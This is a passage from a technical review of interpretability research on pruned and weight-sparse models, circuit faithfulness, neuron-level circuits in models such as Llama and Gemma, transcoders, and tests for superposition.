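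Individual neurons did not become clearer either. Zhang measured four properties of the 50 most important neurons for each category in an early, a middle and a late layer: how well a neuron's activation separated the category from the others (selectivity), how evenly its responses were spread over all categories, how much they varied within one category, and how much the prediction changed when all 50 neurons were fixed at their averages. None of these improved consistently as more weights were deleted. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the last layer did not improve consistently either.

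These measures are only proxies for polysemanticity. A neuron that detects only fur would still score badly, because it responds to dozens of animal categories. The study shows that pruning did not make neurons specialise in categories, which does not establish that they stayed polysemantic.

The original comparison was also confounded, because Zhang fine-tuned the pruned models but not the dense one. Most of the rise in node share had already appeared when only 10% of the weights were gone, which suggests that fine-tuning may have contributed. A revised version of the study adds a dense model given the same fine-tuning. In the last layer, average selectivity (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.853 in the original dense model, 0.773 in the fine-tuned dense model and 0.791 in the model with 70% of its weights deleted. Fine-tuning therefore lowered selectivity more than pruning did, and pruning may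 even have raised it slightly, though pruning had the opposite effect in a second vision model.

The revised version of Zhang's paper gives little support to its original suggestion that pruning makes a model spread its computation over more neurons. A stricter search compared circuits of equal fidelity. The dense model's circuits used about 15% of the nodes, and the 70%-sparse models' circuits used less than one percentage point more. The eight most informative neurons in an early layer also identified a category about as well after pruning as before.

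This is weak evidence about extreme sparsity, because each neuron kept so many inputs. An MLP neuron in this model reads 768 channels, so it still has about 230 inputs after losing 70% of them. Under the fan-in limit for sparse codes, a layer of such neurons could hold up to 115 features per neuron if each feature used two neurons, and 23 if each used ten. Deleting 70% of the weights therefore leaves plenty of room for superposition, and we should not expect it to force features into separate neurons. By comparison, neurons in the sparsest language models of Gao and colleagues have about four inputs.

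### Neurons that resist pruning

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, found that each MLP layer of several language models has a small group of neurons that need many of their weights. The researchers looked at each neuron's total input to the nonlinear function over many tokens. These totals form roughly a bell curve for most neurons, but for a few they have a very different shape, often with several peaks.

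The researchers measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance. They rescaled a neuron's totals to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, sorted them, paired them with the sorted values of a standard bell curve, and averaged the gaps. An ordinary neuron in Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.05, and one of the unusual neurons had 0.52. A neuron that took only two values, each half the time, would have a distance of about 0.54.

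These neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. To measure this, Sawmya and colleagues divided the difference in a neuron's output by the difference between the inputs for many pairs of inputs, after putting both differences on a standard scale. The average ratio, which they call mapping difficulty, was closely correlated with the Wasserstein distance.

They then pruned weights from only 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer of Llama-3-8B. Pruning the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances hurt the model far more than pruning random neurons, and also more than pruning those with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. The model's performance collapsed once the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances had lost 95% or more of their weights, which did not happen with random neurons.

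A calculation suggests why such neurons need many weights. Suppose two inputs differ slightly in each of 4,096 channels. A neuron that reads all the channels can add up the small differences. If it reads only c of them and its weight vector stays the same length, it can separate the inputs by at most √(c/4,096) as much. With a tenth of the channels, the separation falls to about 32% of its full value, while the variation from unrelated inputs stays about the same. If the whole difference were in one channel, one weight would be enough. A model trained with sparse weights can learn to put it there, but pruning starts with the channels the finished model already has.

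The researchers also divided a layer's inputs into 16 groups of similar inputs and gave each group its own copy of the layer, pruned by deleting 90% of the weights. This improved the accuracy of the unusual Llama-2 neuron by 77% and that of the ordinary one by 18%. Some improvement was likely because 16 copies have many more weights in total, but the larger improvement for the unusual neuron fits the idea that its output depends on more distinctions between inputs.

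Sawmya and colleagues call these neurons highly entangled and relate them to superposition. Features in superposition have overlapping directions, which some neurons have to separate. But two inputs can also be similar for other reasons, such as containing the same word in different grammatical roles. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, treats one neuron separating similar inputs as complementary to several features sharing one neuron.

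Their results suggest that many of these neurons have related functions. The MLP layers in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters use smooth activation functions, which let some negative totals through. Kong and colleagues set only the negative totals to zero in the 1% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances, which made the models much worse at choosing grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. To raise the overall prediction error by the same amount using the most ordinary neurons, they had to alter 20% to 50% of them, and this damaged general knowledge and reasoning more than grammar. A neuron can therefore be hard to prune because it makes fine grammatical distinctions, so this difficulty does not show that it has several unrelated meanings.

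### Circuits for a task the model never learned

When researchers remove nodes to isolate a circuit, the circuit is faithful if the remaining nodes do the same thing as they did in the full model. Earlier work had shown that choosing which parts of a vision model to keep can make it perform well even with random weights. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori's February 2026 replication, looked for a similar problem in weight-sparse language models.

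Drori trained two-layer transformers on short stories, keeping between one weight in 64 and one in 500. One task was to complete prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about ten nodes. Drori then changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male names, which makes the sentences nonsensical. Pruning still found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that gave the "correct" word a probability of about 95%.

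Removing nodes can create a behaviour because the full model may contain effects that cancel. Suppose one node raises the probability of "when" after a female name and another lowers it by the same amount. In the full model, the name has no effect on "when". If we remove the second node, a female name makes "when" more likely. A search over thousands of nodes has many opportunities to create an effect like this, and these prompts used only ten names.

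The nonsense circuit was three times as large as the real one, so circuit size was somewhat informative. But a 30-node circuit would look impressively small to anyone who did not know the task was meaningless.

Zhang found something similar in vision models. Circuits trained to label images of one category as an unrelated one reached 93% accuracy with 19% of the dense model's nodes. Accuracy stayed close to chance when the labels were random and followed no rule, so pruning cannot produce just any behaviour. Zhang's remedy was to train circuits to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, so that training no longer rewards inventing a rule.

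### Nodes that change their meaning

Even on the real tasks, Drori found circuits that worked differently from the full model. In one pronoun circuit, a single attention head carries information from the name to the end of the prompt. In the full model, this head attends strongly to the name. The circuit lacks the nodes that produce this pattern, so its head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes are active almost only on names, so the other tokens contribute nearly nothing. An explanation based on the circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

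Some nodes also had different activations before and after pruning:

- One node was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the circuit.
- Another indicated the gender of the first person in the circuit. In the full model, its activation at the end of the prompt did not depend on the first name at all.
- A third separated questions from statements in the circuit, but not in the full model.

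The change in the first node may be fairly harmless. If the node was near zero on the other gender in both cases, its activation fell by the same amount on all names, and the difference between male and female names stayed the same. The changes in the other two nodes are more serious because those nodes gained a function they did not have before.

Drori's clearest test used prompts with two people, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the correct pronoun refers to the first person. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a model could choose the right pronoun by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model chose the right pronoun in 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must have relied mostly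 on the first name.

Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got nearly every same-gender prompt wrong, as the second rule predicts, but others handled these prompts correctly. A single run could have produced either kind of circuit, and the loss on the training prompts would not have shown whether it was faithful.

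The wrong rule might still be a minor part of the full model. It would help with opposite-gender prompts and hurt with same-gender prompts, which fits the gap between 89% and 81%. Pruning would then have isolated a real but weak pathway and discarded the main one. Drori did not test this explanation, and others are possible.

### How normalisation amplifies what is left

Drori also identified a way for a few nodes to stand in for many. Before a transformer predicts the next token, a final normalisation layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing nodes usually makes the stream smaller, so this layer multiplies what is left by a larger factor.

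Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 along the direction that raises the correct word's score, for a total of 10. The rest of the stream is a vector of length 30 at right angles to that direction. Pruning keeps five of the 100 nodes and removes the other 95, along with nearly all of that vector.

| | Signal for the correct word | Length of everything else | Signal after rescaling the stream to length 1 |
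|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 30 | 0.32 |
| Five nodes kept | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Five nodes kept, full model's scale | 0.5 | 1 | 0.016 |

The five nodes supply only a twentieth of the original signal, but rescaling makes the signal stronger than it is in the full model. The circuit would get a low loss, and we might conclude that five nodes perform the whole computation.

The last row shows the remedy Drori tried. For each input, the pruned model uses the scale that the normalisation layers had in the full model, so it can't amplify what is left. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This suggests that many of the original circuits relied on amplification, and that the full model spread the signal over more nodes than those circuits contained.

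Fixing the scale did not make the circuits reliably faithful. It led to circuits that did better on same-gender prompts in the wider of two models but worse in the narrower one. Drori tuned the search separately for each model and task, and warns that lucky or unlucky settings might explain the difference.

The effect can also bias comparisons between sparse and dense models. When Zhang fixed the scale in circuits trained on the correct labels, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the dense vision model, 19.2 in the 70%-sparse model and 11.3 in the 90%-sparse model. The dense model's circuits had depended most on amplification, so ordinary pruning made them look too small relative to the sparse models' circuits.

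### Restoring nodes at random or on purpose

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already reported that measures of faithfulness change considerably with small details of the ablation. One such detail is the value that replaces a removed node. Gao and colleagues used the node's average activation, while Drori used zero because that usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, even though the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. Another researcher replied that averages had generally given smaller circuits than zero in their own experiments.

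A different reply proposed a stronger test. Ordinary pruning tests the circuit only with all the discarded nodes removed at once. If those nodes don't matter, the circuit should also work when some of them are put back. With 20 discarded nodes there are about a million combinations, so the reply suggested trying random ones or searching adversarially for the one that causes the highest loss.

In the example with two cancelling nodes, the circuit that contains only the first passes the ordinary test but fails the stronger one, because putting the second node back removes the behaviour. The stronger test also rejects circuits that depend on amplification by normalisation. An adversary can put back the nodes that make up the rest of the stream while leaving out the other 95 that carry the signal. The signal is then 0.5 in a stream of length 30, or about 0.017 after rescaling, and the prediction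 fails. Researchers therefore don't need to hold the normalisation scale fixed when they use this test.

Restoring nodes at random can miss problems that an adversary would find. If a circuit fails only when ten particular nodes are restored together, and each node has an even chance of being restored, a random test finds the failure about once in 1,024 tries.

But an adversary can also reject a faithful circuit. Suppose 10,000 discarded nodes each add a random error of +0.01 or -0.01. With all of them present, the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1 in size. An adversary that restores only the nodes with positive errors gets a total of about 50. This matters for networks in superposition, where we expect interference to cause many small errors. The reply recommended making the adversary choose one combination of nodes for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't tailor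 its choice to the errors on each input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to an ordinary language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and trained the pieces so that only a few mattered on any input. Their standard for faithfulness is that every subset containing the important pieces must be enough to produce the model's output. They could not check every subset, so they approximated this standard with adversarial ablation. In a post about the paper, they say that the adversary seemed important for finding the right pieces, and that this casts some doubt on circuits from most other methods, which use random choices or simply remove as much as they can.

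### Faithful circuits and superposition

Drori stresses that these results show a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The sparse models' computations could be simple even if pruning describes them badly. Drori proposed developing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then rechecking whether sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. Some of the original circuits also have stronger evidence behind them than their small size. For example, the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues correctly predicted mistakes by the full model.

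To attempt such a measure, Drori ranked every node in the full model by how much the loss rose when that node alone was removed, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit Drori checked scored poorly. Many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning. They could be part of a computation spread over many nodes, but Drori suspected they mainly keep activations in their usual range, as a constant bias would.

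An unfaithful circuit is therefore not evidence of superposition. The two cancelling nodes together carry one feature, so there are fewer features than neurons, yet pruning still produces an unfaithful circuit. The 100 nodes in the normalisation example could all carry only the same signal, which would be redundancy, the use of more neurons than necessary.

Finding a small circuit does not rule out superposition either, even if the circuit passes the adversarial test. In the code that stores six features in four neurons, suppose a task involves only the feature on neurons 1 and 2. The circuit needs only those two neurons and the later neuron that reads them. Removing or restoring neurons 3 and 4 in any combination does not change the result. The circuit is small and faithful on every prompt in the task, even though neurons 1 and 2 each help represent two other features. We would discover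 this only by testing the same neurons on inputs where those other features are present.

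## Ordinary language models read neuron by neuron

Training or pruning a model to be sparse would matter less if ordinary models already did their work with a few neurons at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model from Meta, the researchers found that about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. They needed about as many neurons as features from sparse autoencoders, which most earlier work had used because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret.

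### Choosing a singular or plural verb

The tasks use four kinds of unfinished sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number. The score is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the other. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs per task to select neurons and 40 others to test the selection.

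To rank the neurons, they multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between the two sentences by the slope of the score with respect to that activation. Slopes in deep networks are noisy, because many nonlinear functions lie between a neuron and the output. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. Arora and colleagues instead used relevance patching (RelP), which holds the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at the values they have on the input. The rest of the model is then almost linear, so a single slope is enough.

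The exception is a multiplication inside each neuron. Llama's neurons, like those in most recent models, are gated. Each one computes two weighted sums, g and u, and outputs σ(g) · u, where σ(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. If both factors received full credit for a product such as 2 · 3 = 6, the credits would add up to 12, so RelP gives each factor half.

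RelP only estimates which neurons matter, so the researchers tested each circuit by running the original model with all other neurons fixed at their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the neurons' effect on the score that remains, ideally 1. They also fixed only the circuit's neurons and measured the share that remained, ideally 0. With about 200 neurons in the circuit, both results were close to ideal.

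Neurons had looked worse than autoencoder features in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had measured the MLP layer's output, which adds together the contributions of its neurons. The channels of that output have no special status, and circuits built from them were about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons. The rest of the gap came from using integrated gradients as the attribution method. With RelP, another attribution method, neurons and autoencoder features gave similar results. Two models from Google's Gemma 2 family showed much the same pattern.

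The comparison may even favour the autoencoders, because an autoencoder's entire reconstruction error at one position could enter the circuit as a single node, however much information it carried.

### What a small circuit rules out

Two hundred neurons over 32 layers is about six per layer. A circuit this small is good evidence against a code that spreads the subject's number evenly over thousands of neurons, but not against codes that give each feature a few shared neurons, since five or six per layer would produce a circuit of the same size. The task also tends to produce small circuits, because the two sentences in a pair differ in a single word and neurons that respond to anything else have little effect on the score.

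The circuit's connections are much less sparse than its neurons. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved the behaviour. They needed about 100,000 connections, or 100 per neuron, to reach 80% faithfulness. By comparison, the string-closing circuit in the weight-sparse model of Gao and colleagues has nine connections among 12 nodes.

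Some of the most important neurons also seem to have unrelated meanings each. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, depending on the sign of u, and the two signs often mean different things. One neuron in layer 30 is negative on plural verbs and nouns in languages other than English, and positive at the end of pairs of names such as "Chen and Sandino". For another, in layer 19, the automatic descriptions mention chemical production for positive activations and French verb forms such as "pourrait" for negative ones. Automatic descriptions can be wrong, but these give no reason to think the neurons serve only verb agreement.

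The researchers also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" After excluding 12 neurons that were active on every task, they found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

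These interventions show that the neurons affect the answer in the expected way, which is stronger evidence than their descriptions. But the explanation covers only 9% of the circuit and only questions about capitals. The neurons could have other functions on other text.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, an older model whose neurons are not gated. Eighteen neurons and one attention head carry most of the signal, and the circuit also works on other sentence types and on Wikipedia text. For comparison, they cite earlier circuits of fewer than 250 autoencoder features in two other models.

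Yao and colleagues also followed the circuit through training. The model had learned agreement after about 2% of its training, using a diffuse set of neurons, and the set later shrank while accuracy stayed about the same. An ordinary model can therefore concentrate a task in a few neurons without any constraint that rewards it. The decline was uneven, though, and the number of neurons needed at the subject fell from 42 to 21, then returned to 41 before falling again. These counts include only the neurons needed for half the effect, so many others may each contribute a little.

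### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons are already a good basis, a transcoder trained to re-express an MLP layer might rediscover them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this with 13 public transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each transcoder feature reads from the layer's input along one direction and writes to its output along another. A feature counted as a neuron feature if both directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Both thresholds are far above chance, since in a model with 2,560 channels and 10,240 neurons per layer, the neuron direction closest to a random one would typically have a similarity below 0.1.

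They counted each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. A gated neuron's activation is strongly positive when g and u are both large, so it responds to the sum of its two input directions, and strongly negative when g is large and u is very negative, so it responds to their difference. If the two signs have unrelated meanings, the neuron stores two features that can never be active together, like the opposite pairs in the toy networks. A layer could hold twice as many features as neurons even if every sign of every neuron had one clear meaning.

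Neuron features were a small part of most transcoders but were active far more often than other features. Two thirds of the way through the layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The table gives averages over many layers for eight of the transcoders, using the stricter threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Share of activations, first half of layers | Share of activations, second half |
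|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |

The rise from early to late layers is clear in the Gemma 3 models but not in all the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make transcoders less likely to copy them. They also found that the result depends on how the transcoder was trained, which could explain some of the differences between models.

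The features that did not match neurons often looked arbitrary. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights within each pair. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. Many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training.

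A second training method gave a different result. Of its 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred with different starting weights, but only 13,000 matched neurons, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching an individual neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these features are. Their recurrence doesn't establish that the model uses them, but it makes it hard to dismiss every feature that doesn't match a neuron as noise from training. A feature that doesn't match a neuron may still be real, since a transcoder trained on the Sparse Transformer, whose real units were known, recovered those units only approximately.

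### Better predictions, worse reconstruction

Shabalin and Piotrowski then used the neurons themselves as a sparse description of the model. On each token, they kept the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the others to zero. They adjusted the result with a trained linear map, the same for every input, which can rescale the output and restore the removed neurons' average contribution.

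They compared this model with ones in which transcoders replaced the MLP layers. The pruned neurons came closer to the original model's predictions (lower Kullback–Leibler divergence), while the transcoders came closer to the MLP layers' outputs. Without the linear map, the pruned neurons were worse on both measures, and in Gemma 3 4B their squared error was larger than that of a constant guess.

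Both results can be true because later layers do not depend equally on every part of an MLP layer's output. Suppose the output has two independent parts of equal size, and later layers use only one of them. A description that reproduces the useful part exactly and omits the other has a relative squared error of 50% but leaves the predictions unchanged. A description that reproduces both parts at 80% of their size has an error of 4% but weakens the useful part by a fifth. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that transcoders use some of their capacity on structure that does not affect the model's behaviour.

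The comparison may favour the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match the original model's predictions. The researchers don't describe such a step for the transcoders, which might do better with the same final adjustment.

The result is also weak evidence about whether the surviving neurons share features. In the code that assigns each of 5,000 features a random pair of the 1,000 neurons, each neuron serves about ten features, yet keeping only the ten most active neurons preserves nearly everything when five features are active.

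### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten passages that activated one neuron and ten that activated another, then asked it which neuron a new passage activated. Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A neuron that has one meaning when it activates most strongly often has others when it activates less strongly, as many neurons did in the absolute-value networks.

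Transcoder features seem to leave out some of these other meanings. A typical neuron feature in this layer was active only about a third as often as its neuron, mostly on text where the neuron was also active. So a match between a feature and a neuron doesn't show that the neuron has only one meaning. The feature may capture the neuron's main meaning, while the rest is spread across other features or left in the transcoder's error.

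One case shows how several neurons can specify a meaning that none of them has alone. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red", but also to words such as "transparent" and "visibility".
- Neuron 7405 responds to many colours and to the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 responds to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

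Only "red" fits all three. In one of the researchers' transcoders, a feature is active only on "red", and the feature's output direction is close to a weighted sum of four neurons, mainly 5039 and 7405. The cosine similarity is 0.85 for the sum and 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. This resembles the codes in which each feature has a small group of shared neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider it weak evidence for superposition, because it comes from one prompt and the "red" features differ between transcoders.

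A broader test suggests that such combinations are common. For 50 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers sorted each neuron's activations into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active. They then hid the original neuron and showed a language model only text that activated the four other neurons closest to each cluster. The language model matched passages to the correct one of two clusters 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the other active neurons often indicate which of a neuron's meanings applies, but the test doesn't show whether later layers use them to tell the meanings apart.

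### Phrases without a neuron of their own

Two-word phrases such as "social security" are useful in the search for superposition because there are far too many for each to have its own neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* introduced a test based on them, and Shabalin and Piotrowski extended it to 1,500 phrases. For each phrase, they trained a simple classifier to recognise it from the activations of a few neurons in the first six layers. Half the examples contained the phrase, and the rest contained only one of its words in the corresponding position, so that recognising a single word would not be enough.

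The reported mean AUC for neurons in Gemma 3 4B is 0.988. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The mean was between 0.98 and 0.99 with eight neurons, depending on the layer, and between 0.85 and 0.89 with one neuron.

On ordinary text, the best single neuron for each phrase had its strongest activation on that phrase in essentially none of the cases, compared with 76% for the features of a transcoder. The neurons therefore carry enough information to recognise the phrases, although no neuron is devoted to any of them.

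A classifier can recognise a phrase that the network has not computed, so what looks like superposition here may not be. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 whenever "social" is the previous word, and another outputs 1 whenever "security" is the current word. Their sum is 2 for the phrase and 1 when only one of the words is present, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases with an AUC of 1. Neither neuron detects the phrase, and only the classifier combines them.

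In the same example, a neuron that detects only "social" separates the phrase from half the negative examples and ties with the other half, which gives a baseline AUC of 0.75. The best real neurons scored higher, which suggests that some of them respond more strongly when both words are present. But that response may not serve any purpose, since ANDs can be read even from the untrained random layers of Hänni and colleagues.

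A later neuron that responds to the combination and changes the next-word prediction would be better evidence that the model uses the phrase. If erasing the combined signal while preserving the signals for the two words had no effect, the high AUC would show only that an outside observer can detect the phrase from the activations. The phrase test did not include this intervention.

The transcoder features do not settle the question either. Classifiers using two different transcoders for Qwen 3 4B recognised phrases about equally well, but 22% of the selected features in one transcoder activated most strongly on the phrase, compared with 3% in the other. The model was the same, so the difference came from how the researchers trained the transcoders.

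Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, matched phrases much more often. In 20% of cases, the best neuron in the blocks that run only on some tokens activated most strongly on the phrase. Each layer of this model has about 92,000 neurons, nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B, so there is less need for phrases to share neurons. This fits Elhage and colleagues' expectation that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, although the two models also differ in other ways.

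### A student with a quarter of the neurons

Researchers don't know every feature in an ordinary layer, so it is hard to say what its neurons share. Shabalin and Piotrowski avoided this problem by treating the neurons of one layer as the functions to compute. They trained narrower "student" layers to reproduce the output of a "teacher", the 10,240-neuron layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B.

Even a student as wide as the teacher had close matches for only 73% of the teacher's neurons. A student with 2,560 neurons had close matches for 6%, and one with 1,280 had close matches for 1%. The outputs degraded much less, with a relative squared error of 2% for the widest student and 15% for the narrowest. The narrow students therefore reproduced much of the output with neurons unlike the teacher's.

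To see whether the students still represented the missing neurons, the researchers measured how well the output along each teacher neuron's output direction separated the tokens on which that neuron was among the 32 most active from all other tokens. They counted a neuron as represented if the student preserved at least 70% of this separation. The student with 2,560 neurons represented about 9% of teacher neurons while also having a similar neuron for each, by a looser standard of similarity than before. It represented another 7% without having a similar neuron.

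One of these teacher neurons fires on opening parentheses. The student has a neuron that also fires on some opening parentheses, but it pushes the output in the wrong direction. Several other punctuation neurons compensate for this, and a neuron for em dashes can produce the separation on its own. The same neuron also helps represent several other teacher neurons. Matching neurons by what activates them would therefore pick the wrong student neuron.

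The experiment is good evidence that training can lead a narrow layer to share its neurons among functions, but weaker evidence that the layer computes more functions than it has neurons. The student represents 16% of the teacher's neurons, or about 1,640, which is fewer than its own 2,560 neurons. However, the 70% threshold may miss many functions that the student computes less accurately.

The measure also has limits as a sign of representation, because much of what it counts as missing can be partly recovered from the student. When the researchers predicted the teacher neurons' activations from all of the student's neurons, they could explain 86% of the variance for a typical duplicated neuron, 62% for one represented without a match, and 53% for neurons that met neither standard. Again, this does not establish that the student's output depends on the recovered information.

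### Unused activity or missing computation

A few strong neurons leave much of what an ordinary layer contains unexplained, but the model may hardly use the rest. The better predictions from pruned neurons support this view. So does a test in which Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the original MLP layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The neuron features alone matched the original as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the other features reached only 0.05.

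Those results are averages over ordinary text, and an average can hide rare features almost completely. The researchers chose phrases that occurred at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens. If a description of the model lost one of the rarest of these phrases, and the prediction became one nat worse each time it appeared, the average loss would rise by only 0.000003 nats per token. Losing a thousand such phrases would add 0.003. Superposition works best for rare features, which are the ones an average is most likely to miss.

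Another difficulty is that removing a group of features on its own is a poor test of whether the model uses them, as a test on arithmetic shows. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B mainly to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that wrote to the same part of the output, of which 63 closely matched neurons and 24 matched them less well. Removing the 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers considered them artefacts of training. Removing the 63 reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 75%, but removing all 87 reduced it to 31%, so the 24 mattered a great deal once the others were gone. The 24 may carry a redundant copy of the signal, or their directions may overlap with those of the neurons, so that removing them takes away more of the same signal.

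The other possibility is that sparse neuron circuits leave out real computation. The clearest evidence is in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced predictions in Gemma 3 27B and kept only the ten most influential transcoder features per token. Of the features they kept, 77% of those in the last third of the layers matched neurons, compared with 11% of those in the first third. They note that this agrees with earlier evidence of more computation in superposition in early layers. At typical circuit sizes, Gemma transcoders also accounted for more of a prediction than the same number of neurons did. A single transcoder feature, such as the one for "red", may replace several neurons in a circuit.

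Strong activations of single neurons explain much of what late layers contribute to ordinary predictions, so the old view of neurons as hopelessly mixed was too pessimistic. Small groups of neurons probably do additional computation, especially in early layers and on rare inputs, but nobody has measured how much. Reconstruction error overestimates the amount because it includes activity that doesn't affect the model's output. Studying the circuit for a single task leads to an underestimate, since it leaves out what the same neurons do on other tasks.

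## Tests for superposition that remains in a sparse model

A model can have small circuits and readable neurons and still use superposition, so detecting any that remains in a sparse model requires tests designed for that purpose. Most of these tests come from work on dense models, and some of their results mean something different in sparse ones.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* bases its case for superposition on two claims. The first is that the model has more features than neurons. The second is that the neuron basis matters, so training would give features their own neurons if there were enough of them. If the second claim were false, polysemantic neurons might only mean that the features point in directions rotated relative to the neuron basis.

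The evidence for the first claim is an argument, not a count. GPT-3 can probably recognise the names of more people than it has neurons (5 million), and recognising a name that covers several tokens takes a nonlinear step. The argument is weaker for small sparse models. The Sparse Transformer has about 41,000 neurons for modelling simple children's stories, and nobody has shown that this requires more features than neurons.

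### Comparing neurons with random mixtures

To test the second claim, the researchers used 21 compound words, such as "social security", and layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B. For each compound word, they picked the 100 neurons whose average activation differed most between the full compound and text with only one of its words. They trained a classifier on each neuron alone and recorded the 50 best scores. They then repeated the procedure five times, each time first multiplying the layer's activations by a different random matrix. This multiplication works roughly like a rotation and makes each new coordinate a mixture of all the neurons.

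The real neurons predicted the phrases better than the mixtures did. If the features had no relation to the neurons, the mixtures should have done about as well.

This test can show that the neuron basis matters, but not that single neurons are the features. For a rough estimate, suppose a phrase shifts the activations of 8,192 neurons by a total length of 1, and all directions are equally noisy. The best of 8,192 random directions picks up about 0.04 of the shift. A single neuron picks up all of it if the phrase affects only that neuron, 0.32 if the phrase affects ten neurons equally, and 0.1 if it affects 100. The best neuron would therefore beat the best random direction until the phrase affected about 500 neurons.

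The scores of the lower-ranked neurons give more information about how widely a phrase is spread across neurons. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but all 50 scored well. As the researchers let a classifier use more neurons, its loss fell steadily up to a certain number of neurons and then levelled off. They suggest that this number may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase, although a classifier can also use neurons that the model ignores.

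Composition can look like superposition in this test. If a model has separate neurons for living people, women and footballers, those three neurons together can identify a living female footballer, though none can alone. Checking what else the neurons respond to helps distinguish the two cases. The researchers found three neurons whose summed activation distinguished "social security" almost perfectly from other word pairs, but each also fired on many unrelated phrases.

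A sparse model needs a further control, because individual neurons can outperform mixtures of neurons even in an untrained model. With TopK and random weights, at most eight neurons in a Sparse Transformer layer would be active on a token, so the signal for a phrase would already be concentrated in a few neurons. The control compares the neurons' advantage in the trained model with their advantage in an untrained model under the same constraint. In a weight-sparse model, researchers could also run the test on the residual stream's channels, since sparse weights distinguish those channels from other directions.

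*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also looks for a sign of superposition in the weights. Suppose n features, of which only one is ever present, lie evenly around a circle of radius α in two dimensions. A ReLU readout recovers them exactly if

α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1, with a bias of −α² cos(2π/n).

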